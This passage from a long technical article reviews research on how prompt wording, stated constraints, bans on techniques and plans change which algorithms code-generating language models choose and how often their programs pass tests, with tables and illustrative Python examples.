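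GPT-4o's pass rate ranged from 47.1%, with only the instruction to think step by step, to 57.5%, with the signature and examples. The signature clearly helped all three models, and the examples helped GPT-4o and Llama 3 but not Mistral. The other three additions had no significant effect on correctness.

One description asks for a function that converts nanoseconds to a time in a fixed format, but only the signature, `hydrate_time(nanoseconds, tz=None)`, shows that the function also takes a time zone. Without the signature, a model may write a sensible function that the rest of the project can't call. Many failures without a signature involved the wrong number or order of inputs. The list of packages sometimes backfired when it named a package that existed only in that project, because the model could invent functions and try to import them.

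Signatures and examples also led to more complex code with more warning signs of poor maintainability. Khojah and colleagues measured this only on functions that passed, so the code may have been more complex because signatures and examples let the models solve harder tasks.

Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, measured how much detail a model needs. GPT-4.1 wrote a full step-by-step description of each task from its correct solution, and a smaller model condensed this into summaries of 10 to 200 words. The tasks came from HumanEval and from ParEval, a set of scientific computing problems in C++. Some of the ParEval tasks required code that runs on several processor cores at once. These are the pass rates of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B:

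| Description in the prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, parallel code |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the function header | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Original | 86.6% | 66.7% |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Full step-by-step description | 86.0% | 96.7% |

On HumanEval, the model scored 79.9% with a 50-word summary and 86.0% with a 100-word one, so most of the benefit came early. It solved about ten fewer tasks with the step-by-step version than with the 200-word summary. Zi and colleagues suggest that too much text may overload the model. On the parallel tasks, more detail kept helping, up to the full description.

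The 96.7% is high partly because the researchers edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 full descriptions for the parallel tasks until this same model solved each task at least 80% of the time. The descriptions also give the correct algorithm step by step, so the model mainly has to translate it into code.

Zi and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 label what the summaries contained. Longer summaries more often described the inputs and outputs, unusual cases and the steps of the program, but they named algorithms and data structures only slightly more often. The researchers did not add these details one at a time, so it is not certain which ones raised the scores.

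Adding a new fact and repeating one already in the prompt can therefore have different effects. A new fact, such as the rounding rule for the shopping bill, rules out programs that would fail. Repeating a fact makes the prompt more robust if another part is vague. But every added line takes time to read and, if Akli and colleagues are right, may occasionally lead the model to reproduce the wrong solution. The evidence that supplying missing facts helps is much stronger than the evidence for that risk.

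### Differences between tasks and models

Prompts for the same task can also differ in tone. In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite HumanEval tasks as if the writers were programmers in eight moods, such as focused, tired or frustrated, and with different personalities, such as a cautious engineer or an eager beginner. They made 30 versions of each task at each of three strengths of rewriting. Fourteen open models then each wrote 16 programs for every version.

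Ignoring direction, the pass rate changed by an average of 7.8 points with light rewriting, 8.2 with moderate and 7.8 with heavy. If the mood mattered much, heavier rewriting should have had a larger effect. Some of the change is noise. For a task that a model solves half the time, a pass rate measured from 16 programs is off by about 10 points on average. The paper also reports averages for each model family of 20 to 24 points on emotional prompts, but doesn't explain why these are so much higher.

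Ma and colleagues measure a model's stability as 1 minus the average difference between its score on the original prompt and its scores on the rewritten ones. These scores give more weight to programs that the model considered likely. Of the 14 models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had the highest pass rate, 82.0%, and the lowest stability. The most stable model had only 1.5 billion parameters. High stability means little without a high pass rate, because a model that fails every task under every wording would have a stability of 1. Better models tended to be less stable, but the sample is too small to establish a trend.

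Larger models are not necessarily less affected by missing information. When Akli and colleagues deleted one requirement from HumanEval tasks, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost 9.7 points, while CodeLlama 7B lost 7.9.

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, looked for the smallest change to a task description that breaks a model's solution. They took 900 Java tasks and replaced up to five words in each description with words of similar meaning, producing an average of 236 versions per task. They had a model write a program for each version, starting with the one closest to the original, and stopped when a program behaved differently from the one written for the original description.

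On average, swapping two or three words was enough to make a model fail. Smaller changes were enough on complex tasks than on simple ones. The models also failed after smaller changes on tasks involving regular expressions, data structures and programs that do several things at once than on tasks involving text and arrays. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 was the most robust of the four models, and Falcon 7B was one of the least robust.

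Models are probably less fragile in ordinary use than those numbers suggest. The software picked replacement words automatically, and some made no sense in context. In a task about replacing one character of a text with another, "character" became "protagonist". The search also tried about 14 versions per task before it found a failure. If a model goes wrong in 5% of attempts whatever the wording, at least one of 14 attempts will fail about half the time. All four models are also old. Current ones would probably withstand more rewording, although nobody has repeated the search on them. The link with complexity is more likely to hold for newer models, because a longer program has more places where a small change in the prompt can change what the model writes.

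### Asking for correct or efficient code

A description can also include a general request, such as that the code pass all tests or run fast. Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, tested this on 50 problems from programming contests run by Codility, a company that tests programmers. The prompt asked for a solution that solves the problem effectively, passes all tests, runs efficiently, or both passes all tests and runs efficiently. Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini each wrote 64 programs per problem.

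COMPASS scores efficiency separately, as the percentage of tests with large inputs and strict time limits that a program passes, so switching to a faster algorithm should raise this score.

The prompts made little difference. Asking for efficiency raised the average efficiency score from 71.0 to 72.4, and asking for correctness changed the correctness score by less than 0.2 points. o4-mini scored 93.7 on efficiency with or without the request, so it had little room to improve. Claude Opus 4 had much more room, but its efficiency score rose only from 33.6 when the prompt stressed correctness to 37.2 when it stressed efficiency. That difference is small but probably not due to chance, because scores for the same problem varied little between attempts.

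A line about speed affected the choice of algorithm far more in the Fibonacci and tree tasks of the previous section than in the contest problems. This may be because the Fibonacci prompt gave no limit on n, so every method was acceptable and the line about speed added new information. The contest problems state how large the inputs can get, so a capable model can already infer that a slow method will fail. Asking for speed also would not have helped much if Claude Opus 4 used slow algorithms because it could not find fast ones.

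### Why scores move less than algorithms

A pass rate combines how often a model uses each algorithm family with how often that family's programs work:

pass rate = Σ (share of the family × pass rate of the family)

If a model uses only two families, A and B, and the pass rate within each stays the same, then

change in pass rate = steering effect on A × (pass rate of A − pass rate of B)

Suppose that 98% of a model's programs that use loops and 93% of its recursive programs pass their tests. If a new wording reduces the share of loops from 80% to 20%, a steering effect of −60 points, the overall pass rate falls only from 97% to 94%. A researcher would need about 750 programs per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting that fall from test results. Sorting the programs by method would give the same chance of detecting the change in method with only about ten per prompt.

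The pass rate changes a lot only when one method is much less reliable than the other. This happened with the matrix programs for Fibonacci numbers and the `eval` shortcut for arithmetic, where the pass rate changed along with the method.

Averaging over tasks hides further changes. With vaguer wording, Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate on LiveCodeBench fell by only 1.2 points, but its result changed on 116 of the 1,055 problems. Many benchmarks also include tasks that leave little choice of method. Khojah and colleagues, for example, used mostly utility functions that depend on other parts of a project, where the prompt mainly affects whether the function fits the code around it.

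Changing a few words in a prompt may change more than a detail of the program. Paul and colleagues compared the syntax trees of the last working program and the first failing one with the tree of a reference solution. In most cases, the failing program's tree was considerably further from the reference. Some of that difference is expected, since a wrong program will often look less like a correct one, and comparing trees doesn't establish whether the algorithm changed.

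None of these studies sorted all its programs by algorithm family, so they can't show how often rewording changes the method but not the score. Akli and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could find out directly by sorting the LiveCodeBench programs that passed under both wordings.

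## Requiring or forbidding a method

Unlike a cue or a reworded description, a constraint takes some of the choice of method away from the model. People often add constraints for reasons of style, but these can also change how fast a program runs and how it fails.

### A tree traversal without helper functions

The following example is an illustration, not the output of a model. The task is again to list the values of a binary tree in order from left to right. The usual recursive solution in Python has a small function inside the main one:

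```python
def inorder(root):
    values = []
    def visit(node):
        if node:
            visit(node.left)
            values.append(node.val)
            visit(node.right)
    visit(root)
    return values
```

The inner function `visit` is a helper that adds every value to the same list, so a tree with 900 nodes takes 900 appends. Doocs, a collection of worked solutions to LeetCode problems, has the same structure in its JavaScript answer, with an inner function called `dfs`.

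Now suppose the prompt adds "Do not write any helper functions". The main function may still call itself, but it no longer has a shared list to add to. The shortest way out is to let every call return its own list and to join the lists:

```python
def inorder(root):
    if root is None:
        return []
    return inorder(root.left) + [root.val] + inorder(root.right)
```

Each `+` copies its two lists into a new one. A call for a subtree with m nodes ends with a list of m values, so it copies at least m of them. If the tree is a chain, in which every node has only one other below it, the subtrees have 900, 899, 898 nodes and so on down to 1. The copies add up to at least

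1 + 2 + … + 900 = 900 × 901 / 2 = 405,450

compared with 900 appends in the original. If the chain runs to the left, both `+` signs copy the whole list and the total doubles. A perfectly balanced tree with 1,023 nodes needs only about 14,300 copies, so a test on small, balanced trees would not reveal the problem.

An explicit stack avoids the copying:

```python
def inorder(root):
    values, stack, node = [], [], root
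    while node or stack:
        while node:
            stack.append(node)
            node = node.left
        node = stack.pop()
        values.append(node.val)
        node = node.right
    return values
```

This version also handles a chain of 5,000 nodes, on which both recursive versions would exceed Python's default recursion limit. It is harder to read, and the rule, which was only about helper functions, has changed the type of algorithm.

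A generator, which is a function that hands over its values one at a time, keeps the recursion:

```python
def inorder(root):
    if root:
        yield from inorder(root.left)
        yield root.val
        yield from inorder(root.right)
```

The code is short and copies no lists, but each value passes up through every unfinished call above it. On the 900-node chain, this again takes 405,450 steps. The function also returns a generator object instead of a list, so a test that compares the result with `[1, 2, 3]` fails even though the order is right.

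The last option is to pass the list along as an extra parameter:

```python
def inorder(root, values=[]):
    if root:
        inorder(root.left, values)
        values.append(root.val)
        inorder(root.right, values)
    return values
```

This is as fast as the original but contains a well-known Python bug. Python creates the default list once, when it defines the function, and every call that does not supply its own list shares it. For a tree with the values 1, 2 and 3, the first call returns `[1, 2, 3]` and the second returns `[1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3]`, so a test that calls the function only once passes. Making the default `None` and creating a new list inside the function fixes the bug.

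The rule is also ambiguous. A model could take "helper functions" to mean only functions defined outside the main one, and keep `visit`. Anyone checking the rule automatically has to decide first which functions count, for example by allowing exactly one function definition in the syntax tree.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on a ban on helper functions alone. Default solutions allow a rough prediction, however. If a model obeys a ban and its preferences among the remaining families stay the same, the share of each remaining family a becomes

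P(a | ban) = P(a) / (1 − P(banned family))

In Narula and colleagues' experiment with arithmetic expressions, 37.9% of solutions written without a cue used recursive descent and 13.8% used the unsafe `eval`. A ban on helper functions would rule out the usual form of recursive descent, which needs several functions. If the other methods kept their relative shares, the share of `eval` would rise to 13.8 / 62.1, or about 22%. A rule meant to keep code compact could therefore make it less secure.

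A user can state what the result must do instead of requiring or forbidding a method. In Nextjournal's *Can I get LLMs to parrot my code back to me?*, a developer asked models for an inorder tree traversal in Clojure that produces values only on demand and doesn't overflow on very large or infinite trees. Those two requirements exclude the version that fills a list, so the prompt doesn't have to forbid it. In this informal trial, the answers ranged from catastrophic to better than the developer's own code, and the wording of the prompt proved crucial.

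### Asking for a method by name

The simplest constraint is the name of an algorithm. Narula and colleagues asked three models for two or three specific algorithms on each of three of their tasks, and repeated each request five times. All 120 programs passed their tests. The classifier gave 73 of them (60.8%) exactly the requested label. Another 45 got a broader or narrower label that still fit the request, such as a bottom-up table when the prompt asked for "dynamic programming". In total, 118 programs (98.3%) complied. The other two came from GPT-5, which wrote an explicit stack in two of the five runs that asked it for Morris traversal.

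A prompt that names a method can still leave the model a choice between versions of it. The bottom-up table and the two-variable loop for Fibonacci numbers are both forms of dynamic programming, but only the table takes up more memory as n grows. A user who cares about memory has to ask for the loop specifically.

These runs include the five in which GPT-5 wrote correct matrix programs for Fibonacci numbers. It failed every time when prompted to act as a professor. If the prompt made no difference, a split this clean would occur in about one of 126 experiments. Naming the method may have led GPT-5 to the standard textbook program, which handles the smallest inputs correctly.

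Cues still influenced the same three models when a prompt named no method, with a median gap of 40 points in the main experiment.

The 98.3% figure is for textbook tasks whose algorithms have well-known names. Jangra and Muresan found that on contest problems with looser labels such as "greedy", about two thirds of solutions did not use the requested approach when it differed from the model's default.

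A prompt can also name a structure for the whole program. Kjellberg, Fotrousi and Staron (2026), in *Strategies for Guiding LLMs to Use Software Design Patterns*, asked 13 models to follow the Singleton pattern, in which a class can have only one instance and the rest of the program reaches it through a single access point. Programmers use this pattern for things like logging or a database connection. The researchers gave the models the 164 HumanEval problems in Java, none of which needs a Singleton, and no model used one unprompted.

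The main instruction was one sentence saying that the primary class should follow the Singleton pattern, with no definition or example. A script then checked the code for three features: a private constructor, a private variable that holds the single instance, and a public method that returns it. If any were missing, the model received a reminder and tried again, up to ten times. The score below is 100 if every program has all three features.

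| Model | Singleton score | Pass rate without the instruction | Change with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98.6 | 83.5% | −1.2 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 72.0% | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek Coder v2 16B | 34.1 | 61.0% | −26.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.2 | 53.7% | −21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 32.9% | +34.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.8 | 4.3% | +55.5 |

Nine of the 13 models scored above 90, though the repeated attempts helped. The effect is large, since the structure never appeared by default.

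Kjellberg and colleagues conclude that the pattern can even improve correctness, but the large gains are doubtful. GPT-4o mini's pass rate of 4.3% on such easy problems suggests that most of its first answers failed for some reason other than the algorithm, such as code that didn't fit the test program, which the new prompt or the extra attempts could have fixed. Models that already did well without the instruction barely changed. The losses of the two small models are easier to believe, because they had little capacity to spare and had to produce a structure while solving a problem.

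Feedback from the script raised the Singleton score for some models. DeepSeek R1 scored 32.9 with plain reminders and 72.2 when told after each attempt that the check had failed. A list of the missing features raised DeepSeek Coder v2's score from 54.5 to 80.1, but its pass rate stayed 11 points below the baseline. Kjellberg and colleagues think the model neglected the original problem while correcting the pattern. More guidance did not always help, and adding two example classes lowered Gemma 3 4B's score from 82.9 to 40.7.

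Requiring a method that a model seldom uses can make its code less reliable. *Loop or Leap?*, a paper at ICML 2026, introduces LRLBench, a benchmark of 3,000 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces. Each problem comes with two verified solutions, one that uses loops and one that uses recursion. Four open models with 4 to 31 billion parameters wrote code under three prompts, which required loops, required recursion, or left the choice open.

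When the prompt required recursion, the share of fully correct solutions fell by 7.7 to 12.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 4 31B, but by only 0.4 points for Qwen3 4B. When the prompt left the choice open, the models behaved almost exactly as they did when it required loops, so the paper concludes that loops are their default. This does not hold for every task, since more than half of the tree traversals in Narula and colleagues' baseline were recursive.

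Qwen's loss may be small because it is equally good at both methods, or because it kept writing loops when the prompt required recursion. A count of correct solutions can't distinguish between these explanations. Difficulty in following code doesn't fully explain the larger losses. The paper also had the models trace programs, which means working out step by step what a given program does. Gemma got 89.9% of these right, the best result of the four, and lost no accuracy when the researchers renamed everything in the code. It still wrote fewer correct programs when it had to use recursion.

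### Forbidding one technique after another

Researchers have mostly studied bans as a way to push models off their default solutions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, developed a procedure they call denial prompting:

1. GPT-4 solves a problem.
2. In a fresh conversation, GPT-4 lists the techniques in that solution, such as a for loop, recursion or a hash map.
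3. The software picks one of these techniques at random, as long as no earlier rule covers it, and adds a ban on it to the problem.
4. GPT-4 solves the problem again under all the bans so far, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

The researchers applied this to 199 recent Codeforces problems of the lowest difficulty and then tested eight models on the results. GPT-4 did best overall:

| Bans | Problems | Passed the tests | Followed every ban | Did both |
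|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 16.1% | – | – |
| 1 | 199 | 11.6% | 75.4% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 198 | 7.1% | 46.0% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 194 | 5.2% | 33.0% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 176 | 2.3% | 26.1% | 0% |
| 5 | 97 | 2.1% | 14.4% | 0% |

The last column matters most to someone who relies on tests. With one ban, about 70% of the programs that passed also obeyed it. With three, about 31% obeyed them all, so more than two thirds of the programs that passed broke at least one ban without failing a test.

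Compliance also fell faster than it would if the bans were independent and equally hard to follow. If GPT-4 followed each ban independently with a probability of 75.4%, it would follow all five in 24% of cases (0.754⁵), but it did so in only 14.4%. One reason could be that each new ban targets the method GPT-4 had just used, so the list always contains its usual methods. Another could be that the banned techniques are often basic. It is unusual to ask for a program without loops or if statements, and a random choice of bans may leave no reasonable solution.

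The bans did bring out less common methods. The researchers compared GPT-4's programs with 30 human solutions per problem. The share of GPT-4's techniques that appeared in none of the human solutions rose from 4.5% without bans to 15.3% with five. These figures include techniques from programs that did not work, and with five bans nearly all of the programs failed.

*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 551 problems with stacked bans, built to avoid impossible combinations. One model writes a ban that rules out the method in the latest solution. A solver then has a few attempts to find another method, with feedback from the tests and from a model that checks the rules. If the solver succeeds, the ban stays and the next round begins; otherwise the process stops. Every ban in the set therefore has a working program that obeys it, at least according to these checks.

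Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in the study, solved fewer than 60% of these problems in one attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 23.5%, and Qwen2.5 7B solved 4.1%. These rates don't isolate the effect of the bans, because Wang and colleagues started from difficult tasks and removed every problem that GPT-4 solved in all five attempts. Some problems are also faulty, as human experts judged 89.1% of a sample from the whole benchmark to be valid.

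Reasoning before answering clearly helped models on the problems with bans, but hardly at all on the benchmark's other problems, which ask them to combine techniques from different fields. This is probably because a model can try a method in its reasoning, notice that it breaks a rule, and replace it before writing any code. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 solved more problems than smaller ones, but their programs differed no more from an ordinary solution.

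A list of permitted functions is a stricter kind of ban, since it excludes every other function. In *Function-constrained Program Synthesis*, Hajali and Budvytis (2023) wrote replacements for 21 common Python functions under new names, such as `get_length` for `len`, and told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to call no other functions. GPT-4 used at least one replacement in 92.1% of its HumanEval solutions, but 42.7% also contained a function that was not on the list. Forbidden calls did not count as errors, but GPT-4's pass rate still fell from 85.4% to 73.9%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 71.3% to 65.8%.

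The replacements did the same work as the originals, so Hajali and Budvytis blame the unfamiliar names. They then tried adding helpers instead of banning them. Whenever GPT-3.5 failed a problem, another model wrote a new helper function out of the permitted ones and added it to the list. With helpers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 solved 73.1% of the problems, slightly more than it did without any restriction. Part of the gain must come from the second attempt at problems it had failed, but the result suggests that a suitable helper can make up for restrictions on other functions.

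### Why models break rules

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) tested how much a rule's difficulty depends on a model's habits. Each of its 12 programming tasks had six rules, two of which went against what a model would normally write. One task, for example, required a program that analyses code to use only text patterns, not Python's built-in parser. Over 247 runs, the models followed 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the rules that opposed their habits.

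Of the 47 violations, 36 came from two rules about styling web pages, which the models broke in 17 of 21 and 19 of 21 runs. Both rules required CSS Modules, a system that keeps styles in a separate file, but the models tended to write styles directly into the page code. Without these two rules, compliance with the unwelcome rules was about 98%. One of the two tasks also required the whole program to fit in a single file, which ruled out a separate style file, so the prompt caused some of the failures.

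In a follow-up with Anthropic's Claude Opus, Tang tested eight more rules against common habits, such as a ban on Python's logging module. Opus followed seven of them every time but broke the eighth, a ban on Python's `urllib` library for web addresses and requests, in all nine runs. It correctly wrote the request with lower-level tools, but then called `urllib.parse` to split the address into parts. Opus may have read the rule as banning only the library's request function, which is a reasonable guess about what the user wanted.

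The same ban can work almost perfectly against one habit and fail against another, depending on how strong the habit is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban divides the odds of a model using the forbidden method by 100. If the model would otherwise use the method half the time, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:100, and it breaks the rule in about 1% of programs. If it would use the method 90% of the time, it breaks the rule in about 8%. If it would use the method 99.9% of the time, the odds fall from 999:1 to about 10:1, and it breaks the rule in about 91%.

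Bans also become harder to keep as programs get longer. A model meets a requirement such as "use a stack" largely by starting the program the right way, because the earlier code then makes the rest more likely, but a ban has to hold in every line. If a model has a 2% chance of using a forbidden function at each of 30 places in a program, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. The `urllib` failures fit this pattern, since the main part of the program obeyed the rule and a minor step broke it. *IFEvalCode* (2025), a benchmark of coding tasks with explicit rules, similarly reports that many models go back to their usual constructs under rules such as "no recursion", especially in long tasks and long conversations.

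Some rules are also harder to follow than others. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) found that models followed 73.6% of the rules about the programming environment and 71.3% of those about the surrounding code. They did much worse on rules about data structures and code quality, with closed models reaching 52.7% on code quality and open models 3.5%. It is clear whether a program imports a library, but an instruction like "keep the code maintainable" doesn't specify what counts as complying.

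The length and format of a rule seem to matter little. Tang wrote every set of rules in three ways: as full sentences, as short phrases, and as coded tags such as `[!Y]NO_TW` for "do not use Tailwind" (a styling tool). Compliance was 97.0%, 96.3% and 97.2%, respectively. The 95% interval for the difference between full sentences and tags runs from about −3 to +2 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely for these models and tasks.

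The results of automatic checks for such rules need to be verified. Tang's script first reported 73 violations, but 26 of them were false. In some cases, the script had found a forbidden word in a comment or mistaken a variable's name for a library.

### "Use X" or "do not use Y"

Tang suggests that a requirement is easier to follow than a ban, because a ban requires the model to suppress a method it was already inclined to use. The study did not test this, and its data offer little support for it. The models broke the requirement "use CSS Modules" nearly as often as the ban "no inline styles", and these were the two styling rules they broke most often. All eight rules in the follow-up were bans, and the models never broke seven of them.

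A comparison between requiring and forbidding a method is fair only if both rules leave the same programs open. "Do not use recursion" permits a stack, Morris traversal and any other non-recursive method, whereas "use a stack" permits one method. A model can also comply with a ban by accident, if it would not have used the forbidden method anyway. The results from other studies therefore don't settle whether models follow requirements more reliably than bans. Models used the requested algorithm in 98.3% of Narula and colleagues' programs, and GPT-4 obeyed a single ban in 75.4% of Lu and colleagues' problems, but GPT-4 is an older model, and the bans were aimed at whatever it had just written.

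*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. AGENTS.md is a file of standing instructions for coding agents working on a software project. The study compared four styles of rule: a plain instruction, an instruction with a reason, a conditional rule and a prohibition. Agents followed prohibitions significantly less often than plain instructions in two of four combinations of agent and model, those with Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In another combination, with Qwen3-Coder-Next, compliance stayed below 1.5% for every style.

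Conditional rules had a more consistent disadvantage. In one experiment with Claude Opus 5, the agent followed 78.0% of plain instructions and 77.2% of those with a reason, but only 64.2% of conditional ones. An agent has to work out whether a conditional rule applies before following it, which gives it an extra chance to go wrong. Giving a reason made no measurable difference in this experiment, though in the other combinations it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

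A ban may also put the forbidden thing into the model's context. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined the model's internal probabilities and output when it was told not to use a particular word. The instruction usually made the word less likely, which indicates that the model had understood it, but often not by enough to prevent its use. In some of the failures, naming the word made it more likely. The experiment concerned single words in ordinary text. The effect may be weaker in code, because a program can use a forbidden method such as recursion without containing the word.

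A clean experiment would use a task with only two realistic methods, such as a tree traversal that must not change the tree. One prompt would forbid recursion, another would require an explicit stack, and a third would do both. If models followed the ban 90% of the time and the requirement 98% of the time, about 140 programs per prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researcher would also need to record the pass rate, since LRLBench suggests that a model can comply and still write worse code.

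Until someone runs that experiment, the better argument for positive rules is that they permit fewer methods. A model told to avoid one method uses its next most likely one, which may be no better. Rules like "avoid this font" in web design have the same problem. "No helper functions" permits all four replacements for the tree traversal, including the slow one and the one with the shared list. "Write a single function that uses an explicit stack and returns a new list" permits only one of them, and both a reader and a script can check whether the model complied.

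## Splitting the task into steps and turns

Dividing a task changes the text in the model's context when it writes code, which can determine the program's structure without an explicit constraint. The model can write a plan before the code, or write several functions separately for a script to join. The user can also give the requirements one at a time in a conversation.

| Way of dividing the work | What the model receives when it writes code | What that text already settles |
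|---|---|---|
| Plan before code | The task and a finished plan | The method and the order of the steps |
| Separate functions | The task and a list of functions with their inputs and outputs | Where one function ends and the next begins, and what passes between them |
| Requirements over several turns | Earlier requests, usually the earlier code, and the newest request | Whatever structure the earlier code has |

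### Three ways to divide one small problem

In January 2025, the data scientist Max Woolf gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a problem he had made up so that the model could not have memorised a solution. The program had to take a list of a million random integers from 1 to 100,000 and find the difference between the largest and the smallest of those whose digits add up to 30.

The three programs below illustrate different ways to divide the problem; Claude did not write them. All of them use this function:

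```python
def digit_sum(number):
    result = 0
    while number > 0:
        number, digit = divmod(number, 10)
        result += digit
    return result
```

The most obvious division is to sum the digits of every number, keep the matches, and compare them:

```python
def difference(numbers):
    matches = [n for n in numbers if digit_sum(n) == 30]
    return max(matches) - min(matches)
```

A number between the smallest and largest matches so far cannot change the answer, so a program can check that first and skip most of the digit sums:

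```python
def difference(numbers):
    low, high = 100_001, 0
    for n in numbers:
        if (n < low or n > high) and digit_sum(n) == 30:
            low, high = min(low, n), max(high, n)
    return high - low
```

Or the program can prepare a table of all possible digit sums and then only look them up:

```python
SUMS = [digit_sum(n) for n in range(100_001)]

def difference(numbers):
    matches = [n for n in numbers if SUMS[n] == 30]
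    return max(matches) - min(matches)
```

| Program | Digit sums for the first list | Digit sums for each further list |
|---|---|---|
| Sum every number's digits | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Check first | about 42,000 | about 42,000 |
| Table | 100,001 | 0 |

The check-first program still has to sum the digits of nearly every number below 3,999, the smallest possible match, so about 4% of the work remains. The table is worth building if the program has to handle many lists.

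The three programs return the same answer, which is almost always 95,931, the difference between the largest possible match (99,930) and the smallest (3,999). Each of these two numbers is missing from a million draws with probability (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about 0.005%, so about one list in 11,000 gives a different result. A function that ignored the list and returned 95,931 would therefore pass nearly every test on random lists.

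The wording of a plan can determine which of these programs a model writes. If the plan is "Keep the numbers whose digits sum to 30, then find the smallest and largest," a model that follows it will write the first program or the third, because the filtering step does not have access to the smallest and largest matches so far. Splitting the task into one function that returns the matches and another that compares them rules out the check-first program for the same reason.

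### "Write better code", four times

Woolf's first prompt contained little more than the problem. He then replied "write better code" four times. This works because a model keeps no memory between requests, as Willison (2025) explains in *Can LLMs write better code if you keep asking them*. Each request includes a copy of the conversation, so the vague reply amounts to giving the model code and asking for improvements.

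In a second conversation, Woolf gave specific instructions. The code had to be fully optimized, use parallel processing where appropriate and contain nothing unnecessary, and the model had to plan its optimizations before writing. Most of the follow-ups informed Claude that the code was still not fully optimized and that it had to pay a $100 fine. The speeds below are relative to the first program of the first conversation, which took 657 milliseconds on Woolf's laptop:

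| Version | "Write better code" | Specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 59× |
| 2 | 2.7× | 9.1×, wrong digit sums |
| 3 | 5.1×, after Woolf fixed errors | 65×, after a fix, wrong digit sums |
| 4 | 4.1× | 100×, after a fix, wrong digit sums |
| 5 | 100× | 95×, correct |

In the first conversation, Claude began by summing every number's digits and switched to a table in version 2, which it wrapped in a class. Version 3 divided the work among several processes and crashed until Woolf fixed it. Version 4 returned to a slower way of summing digits and added another class just to hold the result. Version 5 got much of its speed from Numba, a library that compiles Python functions into fast machine code. It also included monitoring metrics, code to handle a forced shutdown and a formatted table of timings, none of which Woolf had asked for.

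The specific instructions immediately produced a short, fast program. After the first follow-up, Claude introduced a bug by replacing the digit sum with a faster calculation that splits a number into hexadecimal (base 16) digits, which gives the wrong sums for decimal numbers. For almost any list, this version would return 99,735 instead of 95,931. The bug remained through the next two follow-ups, which only asked for more speed, until Woolf pointed it out. Claude built each new version from the last one, so the wrong calculation carried over along with the useful parts.

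As Woolf noted, Claude never removed duplicates from the list, although a million draws from 100,000 values must contain many. The loops he published also compute or look up a number's digit sum before comparing the number with the smallest and largest matches so far. Making that comparison first would let the program skip numbers that could not change the answer. When asked for better and faster code, Claude used a lookup table, a compiler and parallel processing, but neither of these shortcuts.

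Woolf had one conversation of each kind, with a model from 2024, so the exact speeds mean little. Studies with larger samples have separately tested each way of dividing the work.

### A plan before the code

Self-planning, a method from 2024, has a model write a plan and then implement it, and some coding assistants now offer a similar plan mode. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested how much of the benefit of planning depends on which model writes the plan. One model received a programming problem and wrote a short numbered plan that described the data structures and the main operations in order. Its prompt forbade code, alternative solutions and self-correction. The same model or a different one then received the problem and the plan and wrote the program.

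These are the pass rates on 175 problems from LiveCodeBench:

| Model writing the code | No plan | Its own plan | Plan by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 24.6% | 25.0% | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.3% | 27.6% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7% | 50.7% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 66.9% | 66.9% |

In tests of 14 models on two benchmarks, a model's pass rate fell in 17 of 28 cases when it followed its own plan. Many of these changes were only a few points, which could be due to chance with 175 problems. The consistent losses for some models, such as the Ministral family, are less likely to be. But a good plan from a stronger model doubled the pass rate of Qwen3 4B.

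Plans from a weaker model can also make a stronger model solve fewer problems. Qwen3.8 27B solved 58.3% of the problems without a plan and 50.9% with plans written by the older Qwen3.5 27B. The stronger model evidently followed some plans it should have ignored.

Wang and colleagues turned off the models' written reasoning wherever they could. Reasoning lets a model drop a faulty method before it writes any code, so asking for a plan probably adds less when reasoning is on. Their planning prompt prevented the model from correcting itself this way. A model without that prompt could still reason in ordinary text before its final program, which may explain part of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's loss of nearly nine points.

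In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a plan useful by placing comments written by a stronger model at the start of a weaker model's answer. The comments outlined a solution in about ten lines, and the weaker model continued from there. When the stronger model's own program had passed the tests, its comments raised the weaker model's pass rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

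The researchers then changed the algorithm's name or one key step in each correct outline. Qwen3 8B solved 53.6% of the problems in this test without an outline, 70.8% with a correct one, and 48.2% with the altered one. An outline for a different problem lowered the pass rate by 20.8 points on average, more than random text of the same length did. The models therefore tended to follow a plan even when it was wrong.

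The order of the steps mattered less than their content. When the researchers shuffled the lines of the correct outlines, about two thirds of the gain remained. A line such as "use a hash map" apparently works as a hint wherever it appears. This resembles the earlier finding that models nearly always use a textbook algorithm when a prompt names it, but here another model chooses the algorithm and may choose the wrong one.

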